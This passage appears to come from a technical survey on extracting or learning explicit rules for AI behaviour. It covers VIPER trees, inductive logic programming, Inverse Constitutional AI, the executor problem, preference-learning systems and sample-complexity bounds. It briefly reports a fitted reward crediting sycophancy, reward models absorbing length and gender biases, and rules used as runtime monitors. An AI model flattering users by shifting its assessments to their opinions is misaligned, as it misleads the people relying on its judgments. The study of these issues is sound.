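After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. The third step is what it adds to DAGGER. Each situation *s* gets the weight

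V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total reward the network expects from there on, and Q(s, a) is the total it expects if it takes action *a* first. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible action. If the worst move costs 0.1 points while the ball is far away and 10 points when it is about to pass the paddle, VIPER draws the second situation 100 times as often.

On the video game Pong, VIPER's 769-node tree (384 questions and 385 endings) matched the network's perfect score. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. A single question was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189.

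A tree with 9,757 nodes is too large for anyone to read usefully. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to VIPER in general, arguing that people cannot work through a deep tree themselves, even though a computer can always list the conditions that led to an action. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also finds that smaller trees could perform as well as VIPER's. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove things about them, and size matters less for that purpose. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents that act at once.

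### Rules with trainable weights

Differentiable ILP, which Evans and Grefenstette (2017) introduced in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, trains in the same way as a neural network, but what it trains is already a collection of rules, so there is no separate network to copy. It has five steps:

1. People supply a template that limits the form of the rules, and the program writes out every candidate that fits it.
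2. Each candidate gets a weight, and a formula turns the weights into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. The program applies all the candidates at once and averages their conclusions according to these probabilities. Facts can have any truth value from 0 to 1, and "and" means multiplication.
4. Gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the conclusions closer to the labels.
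5. After training, the program prints every rule with a probability above 0.1.

In this example, the assistant's `ask_first` rule has three candidate bodies, each with a starting probability of one third: `irreversible`, `unrequested`, and both together. The archived message was unrequested but reversible, so only the second candidate outputs 1 (ask), and the average output is one third. The label is 0, so training lowers that candidate's probability. The dictated email lowers the probability of `irreversible` in the same way. The deletion of old files satisfies all three candidates, so it favours none of them. After many such steps, nearly all the probability is on the rule with both conditions.

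The actual system gives a weight to every pair of rules that could together define a predicate. If each rule has 1,000 candidates, that makes a million weights. This takes so much memory that the method is limited to small problems and to predicates with at most two arguments.

Evans and Grefenstette tested it on 20 small tasks. From the numbers 0 to 6, it learned a definition of "divisible by three" that holds for numbers of any size. Training can get stuck, and for "divisible by five" only 30% of random starting weights led to a correct program. They therefore run it many times and keep the result with the lowest training error. The system still performed reasonably with up to 20% of the labels wrong. ILASP, the learner of weak constraints described earlier, can also cope with that many errors, although Evans and Grefenstette presented this tolerance as an advantage over ordinary ILP.

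Fidelity matters here too, because the extracted rules can behave differently from the trained system. On error-free data, the probability normally settles on one solution, and extraction loses nothing. With conflicting labels, the probability might end up split evenly between `irreversible` and the rule with both conditions. The trained system would then give the dictated email a score of 0.5, but the printed program would contain both rules at full strength and would always ask.

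A successor called dNL-ILP learns rules without restrictive templates, according to *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021). Other neurosymbolic systems learn readable policies without copying a trained network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* points out that these systems need either carefully designed building blocks or a language model to explain the result.

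### Networks that supply the predicates

A network can also decide whether a predicate is true, which is hard to write down as a rule. Evans and Grefenstette connected their system to a network that recognises handwritten digits so that it could learn rules from pictures. Similarly, a network could read a draft email and give `irreversible` a value of 0.9 and `unrequested` a value of 0.8. The rule multiplies these values to give a strength of 0.72 for the conclusion that the assistant should ask.

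People can read and edit the rule in such a system, but the network's weights still determine what counts as irreversible, and any error there carries over into the rule. This arrangement is common in research on games. Even the Pong tree worked from seven numbers taken from the screen image, such as the ball's position and speed. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that recent readable agents rely on a trained network to pick out the objects in each picture. Some of these agents also use a second trained network to choose actions, so only the description of the scene is symbolic.

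### Recipe preferences

In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) tested the two-step approach on food preferences. They asked 54 people to each rank 21 of the 100 most popular recipes from an Italian cookery site, in three overlapping lists of ten. This gave 210 pairs per person. A pair counted as uncertain if the lists contradicted each other about it, which happened in 17% of cases.

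The researchers trained one network per person, and the networks predicted held-out answers with an average accuracy of 82.7%. They then used ILASP to describe the ten most accurate networks with at most five weak constraints each. The networks used 36 classes of ingredient, but ILASP used only 12 broader groups, so a rule about meat could not reproduce a network's preference for pork over other meat.

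For a global description, which covers all of a network's choices, they drew pairs of recipes at random, labelled them with the network and gave them to ILASP. The time this took grew steeply, so they tried reducing the number of features with principal component analysis, a method that finds combinations of features that capture most of the variation in the data. One version keeps only the original features that weigh most in the leading combinations. The other gives ILASP the combinations themselves. The table shows fidelity on 105 new pairs, and the average running time:

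| Features given to ILASP | 45 training pairs | 105 training pairs | 190 training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.6%, 72 seconds | 71.6%, 1.7 hours | 65.0%, 6.2 hours |
| 15 selected features | 68.2%, 64 seconds | 73.7%, 16 minutes | 65.8%, 1.9 hours |
| 10 combinations | 70.2%, 5 seconds | 72.4%, 13 seconds | 69.3%, 25 seconds |

Even the best rules disagreed with the network on more than a quarter of pairs. Their precision and recall, measured against the network, were only 42% and 47%, which suggests they did badly on at least one of the three possible answers.

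The combinations are fast but harder to read, because a rule about a mixture of many features means little to a cook. The researchers therefore translate each rule back into the few ingredients and cooking methods that weigh most in the mixture. The fidelity figures seem to be for the rule before translation, so the version people read may be less faithful.

More labels did not reliably help. Fossemò and colleagues found that the 190 pairs happened to resemble the networks' training data less than the 105 pairs did, and they suspect that the networks mislabelled more of the 190. If so, the number of useful labels a network can supply is limited by how accurate it is on pairs outside the original judgments.

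They also compared the rules with participants' stated tastes. Each participant had rated ingredients and cooking methods from 1 to 10. The researchers kept the features in each learned theory, replaced ILASP's weights and priorities with ones based on these ratings, and checked how often the two versions gave the same answer. With 15 selected features, increasing the training pairs from 45 to 105 raised fidelity from 68% to 74% but lowered agreement with the ratings-based version from 71% to 61%.

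ILASP can also learn from people's choices without a network. Trained on 157 of each user's own pairs with the 15 selected features, it matched 77.5% of the remaining choices, about five points below the networks' average. But this took 43 hours, perhaps because people's choices are more complex than the networks' labels. With ten combinations, it took 25 seconds and matched 71.8%. Fossemò and colleagues don't report how often the extracted rules match users' actual choices. If the networks' average accuracy and the best fidelity held on the same pairs, the rules could match anywhere from 56% to 91% of those choices. The study therefore shows that going through a network can be much faster than learning from people directly, but not that it produces better rules.

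A local description covers one choice only. The researchers took 100 pairs per user, made slightly altered copies of each pair by adding random noise, and had ILASP explain the network's answers on the copies. With 105 copies and 15 selected features, the results were:

| Size of the noise | Fidelity | Time per pair | Agreement with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 960 seconds | 62% |
| 0.1 | 86.1% | 192 seconds | 64% |
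| 0.01 | 96.8% | 4 seconds | 59% |
| 0.001 | 98.1% | 4 seconds | 58% |

The 98% figure is less impressive than it looks. With so little noise, the network can give the same answer for over 90% of the copies, so a rule that always gives that answer scores well. The averages also leave out the 5 to 10% of pairs for which ILASP returned no rule.

The rules are short. In a typical example, the constraint at level 5 penalises dairy products in first courses, and the one at level 1 rewards vegetables. Higher levels take priority in ILASP, so avoiding dairy in first courses matters most to this person. But the paper describes both higher and lower levels as taking priority, and a reader who took level 1 as the top priority would conclude that vegetables matter most.

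### Explaining agents from their recordings

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* applies ILASP to trained agents. People first define predicates that describe the agent's surroundings, such as `good_shelf(north,1)`. Each recorded step then becomes an example that includes the action the agent took and excludes all other actions.

The researchers tested this on a car crossing a junction, on two robots that fetch marked shelves in a warehouse, and on a game in which two agents defend a landmark against a third. One of the warehouse rules reads:

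`forward :- V1 <= 1; ego(n); good_shelf(north, V1).`

It means that a robot carrying nothing moves forward if a marked shelf is at most one cell to the north.

The study uses four measures of its own instead of fidelity. The main one, the activation rate, is the share of the agent's actions that the rules also recommend in the same situation. It is more lenient than fidelity because recommending other actions as well doesn't lower the score, so rules that always recommended every action would score 100%.

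In the warehouse, the activation rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, which still left more than two thirds of the robots' actions unexplained. The rules explained loading and unloading shelves much better than movement. According to the researchers, this is because a robot can replace one movement with others, such as turning left three times instead of right once, while nothing can replace loading. The vocabulary may also contribute, since none of the predicates records which way the robot is facing. If "north" is a compass direction, the conditions in the rule above don't establish whether moving forward leads to the shelf.

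The other measures are feature coverage, which is how often each predicate appears in the rules, and two distances between sets of rules. Syntactic distance compares their wording, and semantic distance compares the actions they recommend. The rules for the two warehouse robots recommended increasingly similar actions during training, although their wording stayed different. In the landmark game, the two defenders' rules differed from each other almost as much as from the attacker's, perhaps because each defender guarded a different landmark. The distances also kept changing after the agents' rewards had levelled off, so agents can keep changing their strategies even when their rewards are stable.

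The researchers tested the rules from the small warehouse on recordings from harder ones. The activation rate fell, especially in larger warehouses, but stayed fairly high for loading. In the landmark game, changing the distance between landmarks had little effect on the rate.

### Describing, replacing or monitoring the network

One objection to rule extraction is that an extracted rule only describes the network, so editing the rule doesn't change how the network behaves. Where the two disagree, the network determines the behaviour, and the rule gives the reader a false account of it.

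One response is to use the extracted rule instead of the network. Bastani and colleagues did this in a simplified version of Pong, where both the network and a decision tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in tests. They then used a solver to search for any starting position from which the tree could lose. It found one with the ball near the edge of the screen, where the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The network handled that position correctly, but nobody could tell whether it failed elsewhere. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree and proved in under five seconds that the new version never loses. The proof needed an exact model of the game, which they did not have for the full version of Pong.

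The replacement can also lose something that the network had learned. Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, trained a simulated car to put pedestrians' safety ahead of its passengers' safety and of reaching its goal. ILASP described the car's behaviour in three rules, which covered about 70% of the examples. The researchers then let the rules drive in 1,000 random scenarios, with a slow default move for situations where no rule applied:

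| Average per run | Network | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 0.077 | 0.070 |
| Collisions with obstacles | 0 | 0.33 |

Veronese and colleagues conclude that the rules did better than the network, leaving aside the default move. That move seems to account for most of the collisions. But the car hit an obstacle in up to a third of its runs under the rules and never under the network, so the rules are not a safe replacement. None of the three rules mentions obstacles, so someone who read them with obstacles in mind could have spotted the problem before the test.

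The other reply is to let the network keep making the decisions and use the rules as a monitor, which stops the system and calls a person whenever the rules and the network disagree. The rules' low fidelity makes this impractical. The best global recipe rules would raise an alarm on more than a quarter of choices, and the warehouse rules on at least 70% of actions.

High fidelity causes a different problem, because a monitoring rule that copies the network's mistakes will never flag them. In the earlier example with 90% agreement and 90% fidelity, the monitor stops ten choices in 100. If its disagreements are unrelated to the network's mistakes, it catches only one of the ten mistakes and interrupts nine good decisions. A developer who wants to understand the network still needs a rule that reproduces its mistakes. For monitoring, however, a rule learned directly from people's judgments is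 more promising than one extracted from the network, even if it matches the network less often.

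## Principles in plain language written by language models

The office assistant in the earlier examples could learn when to ask its user only after somebody had defined `irreversible` and decided which actions have that property. Language models make this step unnecessary because they can write and apply principles in plain English. A model can read two answers and a person's choice between them, then suggest a reason for the choice, such as "prefer the answer that admits uncertainty". It can also use this principle to choose between two new answers, without anyone first defining "uncertainty".

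When principles are written in plain language, the possible rules include every sentence a model might write, which is far too many for a solver to search. Instead, a language model suggests principles, and the method uses the examples to choose which ones to keep. Methods in which language models write code or logic work in much the same way, but a computer can run those rules directly, while a plain-language principle has no effect until something interprets it, usually another language model.

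### Inverse Constitutional AI

Developers sometimes give a language model a list of principles, called a constitution, and have it judge answers accordingly. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this process. They start with people's comparisons and look for the constitution *c* that best enables a language model *M* to reproduce them:

maximise agreement( p₀, p_M(c) ), where c has at most n principles

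Here p₀ stands for the original choices and p_M(c) for the choices the model makes when it has the constitution. Agreement is the share of comparisons on which the two match. The method has five steps:

1. A language model reads one comparison at a time and writes several principles that could explain the choice.
2. A second model turns each principle into a list of numbers, so that a clustering program can group principles with similar meanings.
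3. The program keeps one principle from each group at random, which removes most duplicates.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every comparison. The principle votes for the first answer or the second, or the model marks it as not relevant.
5. The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices and those that are relevant to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, much as Aleph scores its rules, and keeps the top *n*.

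Testing and filtering, the last two steps, matter most. When Findeis and colleagues replaced them with random selection, agreement fell in all four of their tests, in one case from 87% to 52%.

The table shows how often a model reproduced the original choices with and without the learned principles. The first three rows each use 30 artificial comparisons for both learning and testing. The last two rows use 65 comparisons for learning and 65 others for testing.

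| Preferred answers | Model | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 92.2% |
| False, useless and rude | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 84.4% |
| Those that human judges chose | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| Those that human judges rejected | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |

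The principles helped most where the desired choices differed from the model's own. For ordinary human judgments, GPT-4o did slightly better without them, so an agreement of 68.5% is weak evidence of the principles' quality. The reversed judgments are a better test, and a small reward model fine-tuned on the same comparisons reached only 38.5%.

The smallest constitutions had three principles each and came from two people who had made 9 and 12 comparisons. Agreement rose from 88.9% to 94.4% for the first person and from 83.3% to 93.1% for the second. These gains amount to about half a comparison and one comparison, and the researchers measured them on the same comparisons the principles were learned from. The results therefore show that a model can describe about a dozen choices, but don't show that it can predict new ones.

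Principles can also reveal habits that nobody intended to teach. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles from 1,000 comparisons and tested some of them on about 13,000. In two of the three data sets, preferring the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57 to 58% of people's choices and was relevant to 97% of the comparisons. A developer who trained a reward model on this data might never notice that the model was rewarding length.

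A principle can reproduce people's choices without being the reason they made them. Clifford, Findeis and colleagues had two models write constitutions for the same set of conversations. Both constitutions reproduced about 66% of the choices the models had not seen, but one favoured expressing understanding of the user's concern and portraying a character fully, while the other favoured inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow.

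### The executor problem

Clifford and colleagues also raise a more basic objection, which they published in June 2026. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A constitution is a list of criteria, each of which says which answer is better in one respect.
2. For a given pair of answers, several criteria may apply and disagree, or none may apply.
3. The list doesn't say what to do in these cases, because it contains no priorities or weights.
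4. The system still makes a decision, so something other than the list must supply the missing part. This is the executor, which may be a language model, a vote or a decision tree.
5. Different executors can supply that part differently and so reach different decisions from the same list.

Clifford and colleagues conclude that accuracy belongs to the constitution and the executor together, so the constitution alone doesn't explain the choices.

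Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to delete a folder of old tax records. Answer A is "Probably, but first check whether any of them are recent", and answer B is "Yes, delete it." The constitution has three principles, whose accuracy on earlier comparisons is known:

| Principle | Accuracy | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the answer that admits uncertainty | 80% | A |
| Prefer the shorter answer | 65% | B |
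| Prefer the answer that gets straight to the point | 60% | B |

The first two principles conflict, and the third nearly repeats the second, so a majority vote chooses B by two to one. A priority vote, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, chooses A. The three principles give no reason to prefer one kind of vote over the other.

Removing the near-duplicate leaves a tie. Clifford and colleagues' majority vote breaks ties in favour of the first answer, so the decision would depend on the order of the answers. A language model acting as judge might choose A on the grounds that tax offices sometimes ask for old records, a consideration that is not in the constitution.

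### How much the executor matters

Clifford and colleagues measured how often this happens using three sets of human comparisons and six language models. They learned constitutions of up to 30 principles from 520 comparisons in one data set and 800 in each of the other two. Given the same principles, a language-model judge and a majority vote made the same choice on 73.4% of unseen comparisons.

If the judge and the vote were each as accurate as in the experiment but made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on about 53% of comparisons. They agree more often than that, so the written principles do constrain the result. But on more than a quarter of comparisons, the answer depends on whether the judge or the vote applies the principles.

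In earlier results from Findeis and colleagues, GPT-4o matched 66.4% of reversed human judgments when it applied principles it had learned from them. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched only 39.5% using principles that GPT-4o had written for the same task, apparently because it could not follow principles that went against its own preferences.

Models also disagree at an earlier step, when deciding which answer a single principle favours. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on the favoured answer 72.2% of the time, or 73.0% after Clifford and colleagues refined the principles. A model that judged the same cases twice gave the same judgement 80.5% of the time.

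Clifford and colleagues take the gap between these figures as evidence that models interpret the same words differently. That seems right, but about 70% of the disagreement would remain if the same model voted both times, because a single model contradicts itself on almost one vote in five. Agreement also depends on which models are compared. With the unrefined principles, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed on 79.9% of votes, while every pair that included GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed on 65 to 67%. None of the six is among today's leading models, which might agree more often.

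### Refining the principles

Clifford and colleagues also tested a refined version of the method, ICAI+. It tries each new principle on up to 100 comparisons and discards it if it rarely applies or is often wrong. If the principle's accuracy is mediocre, typically between 55% and 65%, ICAI+ gives a language model cases where the principle succeeded and failed, and the model rewrites the principle.

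Many of the rewritten principles contain exceptions. A typical original principle favours the response that "uses more specific and professional language". A typical refined one favours concrete details about features, except when the user has asked for brevity. The exception settles one kind of conflict in the text itself, as `not standing_permission` did in the office assistant's rule. Refinement brought the executors closer together:

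| Executor | Accuracy with original principles | Accuracy with refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Agreement between the judge and the majority vote rose from 73.4% to 78.4%. The judge gained only one percentage point in accuracy, which is well within the margin of error. The majority vote almost caught up with the judge in accuracy, which is more useful because anyone can check a vote by counting. A developer who uses refined principles can therefore choose a transparent executor with little loss of accuracy.

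A decision tree is poorly suited to counting votes, although it also looks transparent. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endings to reproduce a majority vote among an odd number *d* of principles. A branch can correctly end in A only after at least (d+1)/2 votes for A, since otherwise the remaining votes could all go to B. Each branch like this covers only a small share of the cases in which A wins, so the tree needs many of them. With 29 principles, it would need at least 16,384 endings, whereas a priority vote needs only 59.

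### Learning from a few exchanges

Comparisons leave out people's reasons, but an assistant can ask for them. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced GATE, an early method for doing this. GPT-4 spent five minutes asking each user one of three kinds of question: invented cases to judge, yes-or-no questions or open questions. It then used the transcript to predict the user's answers to new cases.

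The GATE study had 388 participants and covered article recommendations, valid email addresses and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The conversations were often more informative than labelled examples or users' own written instructions. But GATE doesn't write a rule, so finding out what it has learned means reading the conversation.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced CIPHER, a method that learns from users' corrections. When a user edits a draft, a language model writes down a preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points, brief". CIPHER stores the preference with a numerical summary of the document. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones and combines their preferences into an instruction for the new draft.

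Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds per task, using GPT-4 to simulate a user whose preferences depended on the type of document. CIPHER's drafts needed less editing than those of the other methods. A person can read and change the stored preferences, but these are a growing collection of notes rather than a single set of rules.

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, May 2026) describes CLIPR, a method that learns a user's preferences through conversation and writes them as a short list of rules. It starts with a few typical requests (10 or 11 in the main tests) and several possible actions for each, but no information about which action the user prefers. A language model looks for differences between the actions that the conversation hasn't covered, such as hot or cold drinks, and asks the user about them. After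 at most ten questions, it writes numbered rules such as "Always serve drinks cold."

CLIPR then monitors its own accuracy. If it falls unusually far below its average, the model may ask another question and propose new rules. CLIPR adopts them only if they do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions made since its last review. This check helped when a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, because CLIPR accepted only 8 of 33 proposed revisions.

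The table shows how often each method chose the preferred action. For CIPHER, the first three rows give the better of two versions.

| Test | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tasks, simulated user | 83.3% | 64.0% | 72.8% |
| Tidying a house, simulated user | 47.8% | 33.8% | 44.4% |
| Fetching objects, simulated user | 67.1% | 60.3% | 57.7% |
| 30 people, familiar kinds of task | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
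| 30 people, new kinds of task | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

The 30 participants answered up to five opening questions for CLIPR and GATE, then used each method on 55 decisions. On new kinds of task, the difference between CLIPR and GATE was not statistically significant. All but one participant agreed that CLIPR's rules accurately represented their preferences.

Written rules are easier to inspect than a conversation transcript, but the comparison between CLIPR and GATE doesn't show that they are reliably more accurate. Hyk and Saisubramanian attribute CLIPR's advantage over GATE to writing the preferences down as rules. But CLIPR can also ask further questions after its accuracy drops, while GATE works only from its opening conversation. When a simulated user answered up to 15 of GATE's questions about the same 55 decisions, GATE scored 100% on the familiar tasks and CLIPR scored 94.6%.

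The number of questions also understates how much CLIPR needs from its user. It relies on the user to accept or correct every decision so that it can monitor its accuracy. In the simulated tests, these verdicts came from stored answers, and the fetching tasks alone had 309 decisions.

Rules that one model wrote often worked for another, though the results varied with the task and the models. Even a short list can leave a lot for the model applying it to decide. In one of Hyk and Saisubramanian's examples, the rules are to serve drinks cold, avoid caffeine after lunch and prefer drinks that are not very sweet. At 3 pm, the options are hot coffee, iced tea and cola. All three normally contain caffeine, so each breaks a rule. The model chose the iced tea and called it "non-caffeinated style". The choice is sensible, but the stated reason is wrong, and the rules include no guidance on which of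 them to break.

### Descriptions that people can edit

Weights are one way to settle such conflicts in advance. In July 2026, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, presented a preference model whose weights have names that people can read. A language model first lists reasons for choosing each of two options, across many pairs, and condenses them into ten dimensions. For films, these include emotional depth and the intensity of the action. The preference model then scores each option as

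score = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₁₀d₁₀

where each *d* is the option's position on one dimension and each *w* is how much the person cares about it. A network that turns text into 4,096 numbers supplies the positions, and the person's choices determine the weights.

Each participant made 20 choices, either between actions in moral dilemmas (450 people) or between films (449 people). Some participants also saw three statements after each choice about what the model would infer from it. One group could confirm or remove each statement. Another could change its level, for instance from "like" to "indifferent". The program then looked for weights that fitted the choices while staying close to these edits. The table shows the change in accuracy on choices left out of the training:

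| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding statements that people confirmed or removed | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adding statements whose level people could change | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The edits helped most after the first few choices, when the model had little other information. All these gains were statistically significant, but the small loss for films was not. For films, participants still clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that used their edits, and they rated its predictions as more accurate. People's approval of a description is therefore poor evidence that it predicts their choices better, and the same applies to CLIPR users' endorsement of their rules.

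### Turning a constitution into a reward

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues applied a similar idea to a far longer text in *From Constitutions to Control* (September 2026). They had Claude Opus 4.7 divide Claude's constitution into 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Each item has a definition and a scale, so a language model can score an answer on it. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers used 89 of the 329 items in their experiments because many hardly ever applied.

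Gaebler and colleagues had each of three open models rank possible answers according to the constitution, and fitted the weights to these rankings without using any human examples. They could then change a weight, select the answers that scored highest under the new reward, and train the model on them. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made all three models more helpful but also more harmful. Changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments shifted the models' political leaning, including on topics left out of the training.

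Because the weights are visible, the researchers found a mistake in one of them. The reward fitted to Gemma's rankings gave credit for sycophancy (here, changing an assessment to suit the user's opinion), which the constitution discourages. They replaced this credit with a penalty. The trained model's ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user had claimed to like it, even for kinds of text that were not in the training data.

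A limited vocabulary can also prevent a model from learning a bias. The researchers altered preference labels so that they increasingly favoured stereotypical job recommendations for men and women. Models trained with neural reward models picked up much of this bias, while those trained with the weighted items changed little. One item measures whether an answer treats people differently, but none records which gender benefits, so the weights can't directly reward a stereotype. The language bias of a logical learner has the same effect. However, behaviour outside the 329 items has no weight to adjust, and training may change it unnoticed.

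Wojtowicz et al. and Gaebler et al. both partly solve the executor problem, because a weighted sum specifies exactly how the criteria combine. But a neural network still rates how emotionally deep a film is or how harsh an answer is. Like other rule-based rewards, Gaebler et al.'s weights also show only what the training aimed for.

### Whether principles count as explicit rules

Logical rules also depend on interpretation, because somebody has to decide which actions are irreversible. Once they have, the office assistant's `ask_first` rule gives the same verdict on any computer. With a list of principles, interpretation also affects how the conditions combine.

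Principles can express things that are very hard to define as predicates, such as tact or a misleading tone. Some of their vagueness may be deliberate. Laws need courts to interpret them, and Claude's constitution mostly favors judgment over strict rules. These are good reasons to guide a capable model with principles, but they don't help anyone predict a decision from the text. For example, a team that deletes "prefer the shorter answer" from a constitution can't tell from the remaining sentences which decisions will change.

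A list of principles is best treated as part of a rule. It becomes an explicit rule once the developer also specifies which model interprets it, what instructions that model gets, and how to combine the votes. Other people can then run the system on test cases and correct it. The same model may still vote differently on a second run, so the developer may need to average several runs. Replacing the model with a newer version can change the rule even if the text stays the same, so the developer has to repeat the tests after every update.

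## How many examples are enough

Cropper and Dumančić claim that ILP needs far fewer examples than neural networks. As evidence, they cite a network that learned to add ten-digit numbers and coped with 20 digits, but did drastically worse at 100. Whether the claim holds for someone teaching an AI system how to behave depends mainly on who picks the examples and how much people tell the learner beforehand.

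### What random examples guarantee

The standard result applies to any learner that returns a rule fitting all its examples. As Schapire and Cofer (2018), in *COS 511*, state it, the learner needs

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

- *m* is the number of examples, drawn at random from the kinds of case the rule will meet later.
- |H| is the number of rules in the hypothesis space, and ln is the natural logarithm.
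- ε is the largest acceptable error, meaning the share of new cases on which the rule gives the wrong verdict.
- δ is the largest acceptable risk that the examples were unlucky and the rule's error is greater than ε.

The office assistant's `ask_first` rule comes from a space of 16 rules. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 10 × (2.77 + 3.00) = 57.7, so 58 examples are enough. A rule that is wrong on more than 10% of cases has a chance of less than 0.9⁵⁸, or 0.22%, of fitting 58 random examples. Even if all 16 rules were that inaccurate, the chance that at least one of them would fit all 58 would be at most 3.5%.

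Larger hypothesis spaces need surprisingly few extra examples:

| Hypothesis space | Rules | Examples for 10% error | Examples for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ask_first`, four predicates | 16 | 58 | 577 |
| 20 predicates, at most two conditions, negation allowed | 801 | 97 | 969 |
| Timetable preferences, one to three constraints | 1.04 million | 169 | 1,685 |
| 20 predicates, any number of conditions, negation allowed | 3.5 billion | 250 | 2,497 |

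Going from 801 rules to 3.5 billion less than triples the requirement, while asking for a tenth of the error multiplies it by ten.

Schapire showed a class why the number of candidate rules matters. Each student made up a label, 0 or 1, for every number from 1 to 30, and coin flips determined the correct labels. The student whose labels best matched the correct ones for 1 to 10 got eight right, but only six of the next ten. With enough candidate rules, one will fit the examples by luck, so a larger set requires more examples to eliminate such rules.

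The guarantee is weaker for teaching behaviour. People tend to judge the actions that worry them, which are not a random sample of what an agent does. A rule can also be approximately right and still have the wrong condition. Suppose 2% of the assistant's actions are sending emails the user dictated, and these are the only irreversible actions the user requests. Then a rule with `irreversible` alone as its condition is wrong on 2% of actions, well within the 10% standard. There is also a 31% chance that 58 random actions include no dictated email, in which case no example would contradict the rule.

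### Why ten comparisons were enough for the timetable

In the timetable experiment, Law and colleagues reached about 90% accuracy with around ten random comparisons, although the formula gives 169. Much of the gap arises because the two numbers meet different standards. The formula gives the number of examples that guarantees an error of at most 10% in 95 runs out of 100, whatever the target and however the cases are distributed. The experimental accuracy is an average over 2,000 runs for each number of examples, and some of those runs may have had low accuracy.

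The comparisons also carried more information than the formula assumes. If each description in a cautious comparison specifies seven of the nine slots, each description fits four timetables, so one comparison ranks 16 pairs of timetables. With five slots specified, it ranks 256 pairs. Finally, the formula counts every set of constraints separately, even when two sets rank the timetables identically. "Penalise interviews for course 1" and "penalise interviews that are not for course 2" are the same preference here, because there are only two courses.

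### Three well-chosen cases

Random examples are an expensive way to learn `ask_first`. Three of the six cases in the original table are enough:

1. As before, the deletion of old files leaves four possible bodies: the empty one, `irreversible`, `unrequested`, and both together.
2. The archived message was unrequested and needed no permission, which eliminates the empty body and `unrequested`.
3. The dictated email was irreversible and needed no permission, which eliminates `irreversible`.

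In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) study what are now usually called teaching sets. A teaching set is a set of labelled cases that only one rule in the hypothesis space fits, so any learner that fits the cases must find that rule. For rules that require a particular set of *r* properties out of *n*, they prove that the smallest teaching set has min(r + 1, n) cases. One positive case shows which properties don't matter, and each required property needs its own negative case. With *r* = 2 and *n* = 4, the smallest teaching set has three cases.

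The number of irrelevant properties hardly matters. If the assistant had 20 predicates instead of four, three cases would still be enough, while the number of random examples given by the formula would rise from 58 to 169. Allowing negated conditions adds only one case.

Some rules take many more examples to teach. Suppose there are 1,000 possible actions, and the learner considers two kinds of rule: "everything is allowed" and "everything is allowed except this one action". Teaching the first takes 1,000 approvals, because each approval rules out only one possible exception. If the user could tell the learner that there is exactly one exception, a single refusal would be enough. Goldman and Kearns use this pattern to show that teaching a rule sometimes takes almost as many examples as there are rules for the learner to consider.

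The low numbers also depend on a teacher who knows both the rule and the alternatives the learner is considering. A user who could pick out those three cases could probably have written the rule down. The block-building robot also needed fewer examples when the researchers who had written its rules chose the examples.

### Rules that the examples cannot separate

Without the dictated email, two rules fit the remaining five verdicts: ask before anything irreversible, and ask before anything irreversible that the user did not request. They give different verdicts on every irreversible action the user did request. A thousand more verdicts on unrequested actions would not help choose between the rules, because both give the same verdict on every such action.

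This happens whenever a learner works from examples. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, imagine telling two learners that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid. One guesses that "3,4 -> 5" is also valid because it continues along the number line, while the other guesses "3,4 -> 3" because it reuses characters from the original. The example gives no reason to prefer one guess over the other.

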